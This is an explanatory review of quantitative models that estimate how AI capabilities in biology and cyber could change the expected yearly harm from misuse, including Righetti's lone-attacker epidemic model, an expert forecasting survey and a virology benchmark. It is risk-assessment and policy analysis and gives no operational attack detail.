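# Quantitative risk models linking AI capabilities to biological and cyber misuse harm, 2024 to 2026

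## From a capability score to an estimate of harm

A quantitative risk model of AI misuse describes how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, with numbers for how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. Engineers have long used such models in nuclear power and aviation, but they are new for AI. Since 2024 a few research groups have built them for biological attacks and cyberattacks, with results given as probabilities, deaths or dollars per year.

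AI developers test their systems before release and decide, partly on the results, which safeguards a system needs, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now also requires them to state when a risk is acceptable. The tests measure a system's capabilities, but these decisions are about the harm it could cause.

### What a test result leaves out

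Suppose a test shows that a new AI system doubles novices' success rate at a technical task that some attack requires, from 10% to 20%. How much the danger increases depends on facts that no test of the system can supply. If hardly anyone wants to carry out the attack, the doubling changes little. If the attack requires several tasks and novices nearly always fail at the next one, few extra attacks succeed. The improvement also matters less if attackers already have an easier route. For example, if one route works 80% of the time and a second improves from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one works rises only from 81% to 82%. Finally, the harm depends on how much damage a successful attack does, which can range from a lost morning's work to a company going out of business.

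OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about making biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the model raised the mean score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and even if the 0.88 had been certain, it would have been unclear how much more dangerous it made anyone. The researchers tried 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern and counted who reached it, but they listed the difficulty of turning such results into a "meaningfully calibrated threshold for risk" among the study's limitations. The tasks covered only information, with no physical work. OpenAI also observed that bioterrorism has stayed rare even though much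 of the information was already online, which suggests that the bottleneck is something else, such as laboratory access or expertise.

### The general formula

A modeller fills the gap by estimating the missing facts one at a time and multiplying them:

**expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success**

Expected annual harm is the probability-weighted average of possible yearly losses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI calculate it from four factors, the first two being the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines these two into the number of attacks per year. Keeping them separate has some advantage, because AI can lead new people to try an attack and can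 also let existing attackers try more often, and either can change without the other.

Suppose 50 people each attempt a certain attack twice a year. An attempt must pass three steps to succeed. On average, 10% of attempts pass the first step, 50% of those pass the second, and 20% of those pass the third, so the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. If each success does $4 million of damage, expected annual harm is 50 × 2 × 0.01 × $4 million, or $4 million.

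If AI doubles the chance of success at the first step, the overall chance rises to 2% and the yearly harm to $8 million. The harm doubles only because the other factors stay the same. If 25 more people hear that the attack has become easier and try it, the harm rises to $12 million. If there are still only 50 attackers and defenders respond by halving their success at the last step, the harm falls back to $4 million. Such links between factors are hard to model. Murray and colleagues leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of actors, although they would expect more people to try an attack that works more often.

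The test result serves as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity from which experts infer the factors. It is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every AI system can attempt. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and then to estimate how likely an attacker using that system would be to complete a given step of an attack.

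Breaking an attack into steps makes each question easier to answer and shows where attackers get stuck. It also has drawbacks, which are acknowledged in the same methodology. A modeller who lists the routes into a network will miss some real ones, whereas an expert who directly judges whether a certain kind of attacker would get in can draw on knowledge of past outcomes without spelling out the routes. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, and the product of their answers may then not correspond to any coherent attack.

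### Baseline risk and uplift

The first $4 million in the example is the baseline risk, the estimated yearly risk without the AI capability in question. Researchers use "uplift" to mean both the improvement AI makes to an attacker's performance (from 10% to 20% at the first step) and the resulting rise in risk (another $4 million a year). A trial with human participants can measure the improvement in performance, but only a risk model can estimate the rise in risk. Where AI affects several kinds of attack, the modeller repeats the calculation for each and adds up the differences in risk.

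A ratio is a poor summary of uplift because the added harm depends on the baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks matters far less than a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks. A risk model therefore needs an accurate absolute baseline, but this is often its weakest number, since attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The problem is worse in biology. Experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected said that uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten skill in laboratory work make it hard to set credible baselines or to quantify what AI adds.

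A baseline "without AI" could mean a world with no AI at all, or today's world minus one new system. Koessler and colleagues see a risk in including systems that competitors are about to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body, warns that if the comparison is always with the best resources now available, each new system may seem to add little even as the absolute level of ability keeps rising. Fixing the baseline at a certain year avoids this problem, but the comparison slowly goes out of date.

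### Ranges, medians and means

An expert may think 50 is the best guess for the number of would-be attackers and anything from 10 to 200 is plausible. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then fit a probability distribution to the answers. For quantities with no natural ceiling, they use a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits and *m* is the most likely value. With limits of 10 and 90 and a most likely value of 20, the mean is 30. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the upper limit is further from that value than the lower limit is.

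Modellers combine the inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, multiplies the values together and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. The average result is the expected annual harm. The middle 90% of results give the 90% credible interval. Given the inputs, the modeller puts a 90% probability on the true value lying in that range. Murray and colleagues take all the inputs in each draw from the same expert, so that a pessimistic expert's high estimates stay together.

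The results are usually lopsided, and a stripped-down version of the earlier example shows why. Keep two attempts a year. Let the number of actors be either 10 or 90, the chance of success 0.2% or 1.8%, and the harm per success $0.8 million or $7.2 million, with even odds each time. The averages are still 50, 1% and $4 million. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Inputs at their high value | Combinations | Harm per year |
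|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $32,000 |
| One | 3 | $288,000 |
| Two | 3 | $2.6 million |
| Three | 1 | $23.3 million |

The mean is still $4 million, but the median is about $1.4 million. Seven of the eight combinations fall below the mean, and the worst one accounts for almost three quarters of it.

The gap between the mean and the median widens quickly as uncertainty grows. The product of many uncertain factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean is therefore about 2.7 times the median if the top of the 90% credible interval is 100 times the bottom, and about nine times the median if the top is 1,000 times the bottom.

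In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had experts estimate the damage from ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) at small firms. The results were so skewed that the mean was higher than at least three quarters of them. Two accurate summaries of the same simulation can therefore differ severalfold if one quotes the median and the other the mean. The mean is the better guide to long-run harm because it counts rare catastrophes, but it also depends most on the extreme values, which the experts know least about.

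Actual harm can also differ from expected harm by chance. If an attack that kills 10,000 people happens once a century on average, expected annual harm is 100 deaths, but in most years nobody dies. The simulation described above accounts for uncertainty about averages but not for this variation between events. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably understates the total when a few very large events cause most of the harm, and they would model those events separately.

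### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer can decide in advance when it will act by setting a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or size of harm. Other industries have many risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues collect examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

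AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum says this is because capability is easier to measure than risk and tracks risk better than training compute does. The usual biological threshold is whether a system "significantly" helps people with little scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. In its brief, the forum concedes that "significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer must judge for itself. It is hard to see how developers could agree on a meaning without some estimate of harm.

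Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a system. In effect, a company starts with the harm it will accept and uses the formula to work out the capability threshold. Suppose a company in the worked example will accept at most $2 million of added harm a year. With 100 attempts a year and $4 million of harm per success, the overall chance of success can rise from 1% to at most 1.5%, so novices' success rate at the first step can rise from 10% to at most 15%. The company can test for that rate, so 15% becomes the capability threshold.

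The proposal stops short of a strict rule because the threshold depends heavily on the harm per success, which is uncertain. In the same calculation, if the harm per success is $7.2 million, the threshold drops to just under 13%, barely above the baseline. If it is $0.8 million, the threshold rises to 35%, more than three times the baseline.

Koessler and colleagues think the inputs to risk estimates in this field are normally doubtful. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare, very large events and for dangers nobody has thought of. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to attack. Companies also have a motive to produce low estimates once a release depends on them. Koessler and colleagues propose remedies that include outside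 assessors, checks by regulators, and giving each step of an attack to a different assessor. Better data would not resolve questions of value, such as what a life is worth or how cautious to be when little is known. For these reasons, they think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company might keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its risk estimates, if it has good grounds to distrust those estimates.

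Risk thresholds are still useful, partly because they put different dangers in the same units, so that a company does not guard heavily against a small risk and lightly against a large one. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk has turned up is acceptable. Murray and colleagues add, in their cyber report, that a developer that never measures risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. That seems right, and it is a weakness of capability thresholds used alone. However, the same report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues, writing in July 2026, also keep to the 2024 division of labour, using their cyber estimates to inform where capability thresholds should go and leaving release decisions to a wider assessment.

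### The published models

Few models link AI capabilities to harm from misuse. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. For biology, the main ones are *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) and a forecasting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI's cyber work began in March 2025 with a pilot that linked one benchmark to one factor.

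| Date | Authors | Domain | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Righetti | Biological | Rise in the share of science undergraduates able to do a dangerous laboratory task | Rise in the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
| March 2025 | SaferAI pilot | Cyber | Score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | One factor of a risk model |
| July 2025 | Williams and colleagues | Biological | Set AI capabilities and safeguards | Forecasts of biological risk |
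| December 2025 | Murray and colleagues | Cyber | Scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws | Yearly damage in dollars for nine kinds of attack |
| 2026 | Halstead and Righetti | Cyber | AI help in developing data-damaging worms | Risk from such worms |
| July 2026 | Anterola and colleagues | Cyber, with the same structure tried on biology | Share of complete attacks on a simulated company network | Added yearly damage in dollars, by type of release |

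## A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti's model covers only epidemics started with a virus made by a single person or a group of at most five. The attackers may share the ideology of a terrorist organisation or a state, but they do not act under its direction. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", fits the definition, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo does not, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The model counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

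The model focuses on epidemics caused by lone attackers for two reasons. Epidemics can kill far more people than most other forms of bioterrorism, and lone attackers are among the people least able to cause one today, so AI could improve their chances more than a state laboratory's. The model estimates how much more likely such an epidemic becomes if AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus in a laboratory.

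It answers by multiplying six parameters:

**deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

This formula splits the factors of the general formula more finely. "People" and "willingness" together give the number of attackers. The model treats three types of people separately: biologists with a doctorate that involved laboratory work, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else who can afford an attempt.

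### Where the six numbers come from

The number of people is the firmest estimate because governments count degrees. The United States awards about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 science degrees a year. Righetti multiplies these by the number of past graduating classes that still count (16 for doctorates and 25 for science degrees, after allowing for smaller classes and fading skills), by the share of people who could pay for equipment (60%), and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. This gives about 90,000 biologists and 23 million science graduates. After comparing these figures with private estimates, he settles on 150,000 biologists, 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people.

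Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. The evidence for this was poor: he knew of no public experiment on novices, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed. An earlier assessment by 12 experts had given highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. The survey by Williams and colleagues, which polled 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments), implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. As a rough check, he also estimated the figures from error rates in surgery, gliding and other technical tasks, and got about 13% and 0.02%. His own figures are 20% and 1%, with 90% credible intervals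 of 5–50% and 0.1–4%.

These rates depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required, based on the survey and case studies of terrorist plots, and checks this against how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions. About a third of those who put in one month would last three months, and 8% would last a year. The survey's median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success rises from 0.8% after three months to 7% after twelve, so the few who persist account for most of the expected successes. An AI system would raise the overall rate substantially only if it helped people who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

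Operational success covers the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding police attention. Success rates in comparison cases vary widely. In one database of terrorist attempts to acquire unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents (21%) obtained them. Only 2 of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. People who can master the laboratory work are probably more capable than average at the other tasks too, and a model that ignores this will underestimate their overall chance of success. Righetti therefore raises his estimate for novices above the roughly 20% he would give the general population. It is unclear how far he raises it, because the figure is 50% in his text, 26% in one table and 33% in the summary table. For biologists he uses about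 two thirds.

He estimates that a released virus has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. The estimate relies heavily on private conversations, and he withholds the details because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check it.

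He bases his estimate of deaths per epidemic on natural epidemics, which have records going back to 1600. He uses an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources he compares imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from epidemics larger than any in living memory.

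### How many people would try

Willingness is the probability that a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimates that each year 0.3 per million biologists do this, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people. He gives biologists the highest rate partly because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The credible interval for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million.

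His figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million people per year, seems to rest on two comparisons. Past attempts to use biological and similar weapons suggest a rate of about 0.01, assassination plots against American presidents suggest about 0.1, and 0.03 is roughly the geometric midpoint. The second comparison appears to contain an error. His main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, but his appendix gives one. The appendix must be right, because some 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in 14 billion is about one in 400 million, or 0.0025 per million rather than 0.1.

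The appendix also gives a different estimate of willingness, 1 in 1 billion per person per year, or 0.001 per million. This is an average of estimates based on violent incidents and estimates based on the number of people who hold extreme beliefs. The model's figure for science graduates is 30 times higher, and the report does not explain the difference.

A higher figure can be defended on other grounds, because databases miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotter abandoned. Some specialists told Righetti that, for one toxin, the true number of Americans with such intentions was more than 30 times the number of public incidents. But the model's rates are already well above the recorded numbers. Applied to everyone in each group, they imply that two to three people a year spend a month or more on an attempt, or about 80 in 30 years. The weapons database lists 13 individuals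 who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and many of them were probably not trying to cause an epidemic.

### Working the table by hand

The main scenario, "AI Lab and Ops Coach", supposes that AI systems have crossed two capability thresholds. Righetti defines the laboratory threshold using a randomised trial in which 100 science graduates have three months to make a virus. The control group has the internet and AI systems roughly as good as those of 2023. The treatment group also has the best current systems, in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions. AI crosses the threshold if it raises the share who succeed by ten percentage points. It crosses the operational threshold if judges give an average score of 7 out of 9 to attack plans that science graduates have written with AI. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

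The table shows each parameter's baseline value and, after the arrow, its value in this scenario. The last two rows follow by multiplication.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Willingness, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
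| People able to attack | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

A hand calculation gives a baseline of 0.0081 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years. If each attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. This is close to the 0.15% from Righetti's simulation, which has a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario, the hand calculation gives 0.057 attacks a year and a 1.1% yearly probability of an epidemic, close to the simulation's 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%).

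In the model, biologists account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people. In the AI scenario their share drops to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%. Novices matter so much because they are so numerous that a small rise in their success rate adds more capable people than a large rise among specialists.

The report's summary table mislabels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would make the figures failure rates. The detailed section gives nearly the same figures as success rates, and the arithmetic supports that reading. Treating them as success rates gives about 124,000 people who could carry out an attack today, much closer to the reported 89,000 than the 306,000 that failure rates would give. Part of the remaining gap arises because the detailed section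 puts laboratory success among others at 0.05%, half the figure in the summary table. The mistake would be hard to spot from the final result, because the wrong reading gives a yearly probability of 0.18%.

### How much of the rise a trial would measure

The laboratory trial would measure only one change in the table, the rise in science graduates' success from 1% to 11%. Righetti adds several other changes by judgement. He assumes that an AI system able to help novices this much would also double biologists' success, and he raises the success of others tenfold. He also doubles willingness among science graduates and others, reasoning that more people will try something that has become easier. The next table shows the effect of making these changes one after another.

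| Parameters changed so far | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success of science graduates | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success of all three types | 0.69% |
| Laboratory success of all three types, and willingness | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the rise comes from the quantity the trial would measure. If willingness stays at its baseline, the probability reaches about 0.7%, and nearly half of the rise disappears. Some increase in willingness is plausible, but the assumption that it doubles is a guess that no capability test can check.

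The order of the steps affects these shares. If willingness doubled and nothing else changed, the probability would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%, because few of the additional people who tried could succeed. Willingness matters in the scenario because AI has already multiplied the number of capable people. Righetti shows the same effect by varying the two parameters for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success to 10% keeps yearly deaths below 10,000, and raising only their willingness to 1 per million keeps deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushes deaths above 100,000. He warns that risk assessments that ignore such interactions may badly underestimate the total.

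The result is even more sensitive to the starting level of willingness. If we use the appendix's figure of 1 in 1 billion for everyone without a doctorate, and double it in the AI scenario as before, the yearly probability rises from 0.12% to 0.28%, an increase of 0.16 percentage points instead of almost one. Three quarters of this increase comes from the assumed doubling of biologists' success. On these numbers, we would learn little about the danger from the trial of science graduates, because hardly any science graduates would want to attack.

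The scenario also applies the trial's full gain of ten percentage points to everybody. But the trial pays people to succeed and gives them three months, while by the report's estimate only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month would last three. If only that third gained the ten points, science graduates' overall success rate would rise to about 4%, not 11%, and the scenario's yearly probability would fall by more than a third. This adjustment may be too large, since people who see quick progress may persist longer, and those who work for a year may gain more than ten points.

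The operational threshold has no visible effect in the table because the model holds operational success constant. Righetti reasons that AI would bring in people of lower general ability, who would otherwise fail more often outside the laboratory, but that AI help with planning would roughly offset this. The simplification is reasonable, but the model therefore cannot show the separate effect of a better or worse score for attack plans.

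### A second scenario with deadlier epidemics

In another scenario, AI or other technology also helps an attacker identify a more dangerous virus. The test is whether most members of a panel appointed by the US national security community think a design produced by experts would be likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. For this scenario, Righetti raises the estimated chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the estimated average number of deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million.

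| | Yearly probability of an epidemic | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Lab and Ops Coach | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| The same, with virus discovery | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) | About 50,000 (3,000–984,000) |

The probability barely changes between the two AI scenarios, but deaths more than triple, mostly because epidemics are assumed to be four times as deadly. The intervals also overlap considerably. The upper end for the baseline is higher than the central estimate for the Lab and Ops Coach scenario, so a pessimist about today's world may see more danger in it than someone else sees in a world with much more capable AI.

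### Deaths, medians and dollars

The report's figures for "expected deaths" look like medians. With a yearly probability of 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the baseline mean should be nearly 4,000 deaths a year, but the report gives 2,000. In the Lab and Ops Coach scenario, the mean should be about 26,000, not 14,000. Righetti describes the baseline figure of about 2,000 as the median of his simulation in a passage on varying single parameters. That figure also lies near the geometric midpoint of its credible interval, as the median of a lognormal distribution would.

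The true means are probably higher still, because the central values for willingness and for the yearly probability also look like medians. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, intervals this wide put the means at about four times the medians. Expected annual harm would then be around 8,000 deaths in the baseline and between 50,000 and 60,000 in the Lab and Ops Coach scenario. The added harm would be close to 50,000 deaths a year, instead of the report's 12,000. These are rough estimates from the published intervals, and rerunning the simulation could easily check them.

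The report values each of its 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million, a figure it takes from US government guidance and adjusts for inflation. The total is $105 billion a year, which the report rounds to $100 billion. The same method gives about $440 billion for the 50,000 additional deaths in the virus-discovery scenario. Righetti concludes that both scenarios would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

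The value of a life is an ethical choice, and the report's appendix lists several alternatives. The one marked as preferred is $3 million, based on data from both rich and poor countries. At that value, the 12,000 deaths come to $36 billion. The headline figure excludes economic losses, which would add about $0.57 million per death, or $7 billion. The choice between a median and a mean matters more than these choices. With about 50,000 additional deaths and the American value of a life, the Lab and Ops Coach scenario would cost over $400 billion a year.

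### The review by experts and superforecasters

In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters made their own estimates with the same model. Righetti recruited experts he could reach, but deliberately included people who had published different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in the earlier survey, and he did not know their opinions beforehand. He paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each, and advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task.

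The reviewers took part in a small Delphi study, in which participants estimate, see one another's reasons and estimate again. They first gave quick guesses about the number of capable people and the likelihood of an attack. They then read a draft of the evidence and entered a low and a high value for each parameter in a web version of the model. After seeing the result calculated from their inputs, they could give a different overall answer if they did not believe it. Finally, they saw a summary of the group's results and reasons and could revise their numbers. Righetti also pointed out clear errors and inconsistencies to the people who had made them.

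| | Righetti | All reviewers | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly probability, Lab and Ops Coach | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, Lab and Ops Coach | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The figures for the reviewers are group medians. The report says they mostly match Righetti's, though they are somewhat lower for some outputs. That is fair for the levels, given how wide the intervals are. For the Lab and Ops Coach scenario, the reviewers' median interval runs from 550 to 250,000 deaths a year. But the model is meant to estimate what AI adds, and the gap there is larger. The medians for all reviewers rise by 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. The experts' medians rise by only 2,000, a harm of less than $20 billion at the value he assigns to a life. These differences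 are only indicative, because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median of each person's difference. In the virus-discovery scenario, the experts were more pessimistic than Righetti, with a median of 68,000 deaths a year against his 52,000.

The reviewers disagreed a lot, which the medians do not show. For some parameters, two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radical, and two argued the opposite. Some thought biologists could cause epidemics hundreds of times deadlier than novices could, whereas the model uses the same severity for everybody. Five doubted that operational success was a useful parameter to estimate, and one thought it could not be separated from laboratory success. One reviewer did not think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all, while another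 thought its effect might be stronger than others believed.

Three reviewers considered raising willingness in the AI scenario but decided against it, one because it seemed too speculative. This may help explain why the group's median probability, 0.6%, is close to the 0.7% that the author's table gives when willingness is held fixed.

The agreement on levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving most of their own, and people who see a number tend to stay near it. Righetti acknowledges this anchoring and presents it as a drawback of giving reviewers detailed information. The reviewers' quick guesses at the start offered some protection, but the published results are their revised estimates. The larger survey by Williams and colleagues is a better check because its participants did not see Righetti's estimates. He reports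 that its median was about 0.3% a year for the baseline and about 2% for the closest comparable AI scenario, both somewhat above his own figures. However, those questions also covered epidemics from laboratory accidents, and the survey is not a fully independent test because he used it as evidence for several parameters.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is larger groups and states. Including them would raise the total, so Righetti suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that cross the thresholds. How much they would add is uncertain. In the earlier expert assessment, moderately equipped groups already had a 40–50% chance of making a virus, so AI could at most roughly double their laboratory success, while the model assumes an elevenfold increase for science graduates. But a group with more money and skill might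 cause a worse epidemic.

The model also excludes agents that do not spread from person to person. Including them would raise the total, though probably by little in most cases. Biological terrorist attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would require more than ten attacks a year that each killed over 100 people, and Righetti expects that society would respond after the first few. The exception is a mass attack by a well-resourced group, which could kill as many people as an epidemic. The model also leaves out accidents, illness without death, lost schooling and epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, all of which would raise the result.

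Safeguards would lower the estimate. The scenarios describe risk before any new mitigation because they are meant to show how much mitigation would help. They assume in effect that every would-be attacker can use AI as freely as the people in the trial, whose systems never refuse. A company that blocks dangerous requests and monitors its users would face a lower risk than the model gives, but the model does not estimate how much lower. Safeguards help less with open-weight models, since anyone can download these and remove the protections. Better screening of orders for biological materials would also reduce operational success, and faster vaccines would reduce deaths per epidemic, but the Lab and Ops Coach scenario keeps both at their present levels. The estimate is therefore a lower bound only if attackers using AI gain these abilities and nobody responds.

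## What experts and forecasters expect if AI reaches set biological capabilities

Righetti built his estimate from parts, so it covers only the attackers and routes he included. Williams and colleagues instead asked experts how likely an epidemic is by any route, and how their answer would change if AI could do certain things. They did this for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting exercises on policy questions. According to TIME, they ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025.

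### The question and the people who answered it

The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Laboratory accidents and deliberate releases both counted, whoever was responsible. The event therefore covers more causes than Righetti's but requires more deaths.

The institute recruited its 46 experts from faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) had a doctorate. The institute invited the 22 superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity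 probably worry about the subject more than most biologists do, so the expert group may lean towards higher estimates.

The survey by Williams and colleagues is not entirely independent of the other evidence on biological risk. Its thirteen authors include Righetti and SecureBio's Seth Donoughe. SecureBio is the nonprofit that developed the virology test central to the results.

### The forecasts

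The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts for thirteen scenarios in which AI systems had reached some capability. After giving a baseline, participants imagined that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had produced a given result, then estimated the risk for 2028. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five virologist teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. In another, it performed strongly on long-answer questions about biological threats. Participants also considered AI that enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living virus.

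| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

Several other capabilities also raised the median to about 1.5%. The survey may have produced a higher figure, since Righetti reports about 2% for the scenario closest to his own.

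The experts disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. The institute's charts give a 95% confidence interval around each median, but this interval estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. It can be narrow even when their answers vary widely. A later survey gives a better idea of the spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a slightly broader question to a different panel of 77 people. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

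The forecasts also give only the probability that deaths will exceed a threshold, so estimating expected annual deaths requires an assumption about severity. If every epidemic killed 100,000 people, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 deaths a year. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would add 30,000, which is between the 12,000 additional deaths he reports and the mean of nearly 50,000 implied by his intervals. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different events, and accidents may be less deadly than attacks.

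### What the virology test measures

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge that researchers tend to pick up from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, and neither side knew the other's identity. SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. It also excluded a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

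The virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The human average is low, even though virologists wrote the test, because the correct answer to each question is the one a few specialists agreed on, and a single virologist often doesn't reach it alone. SecureBio thinks the models do better because they have learned from text by so many specialists. It also found a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the official answers, so some of those answers may be wrong.

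These comparisons are with individuals, but the survey asked about the best of five teams. Williams and colleagues therefore ran another study with SecureBio after the survey to measure how well teams perform, and o3 matched the top team.

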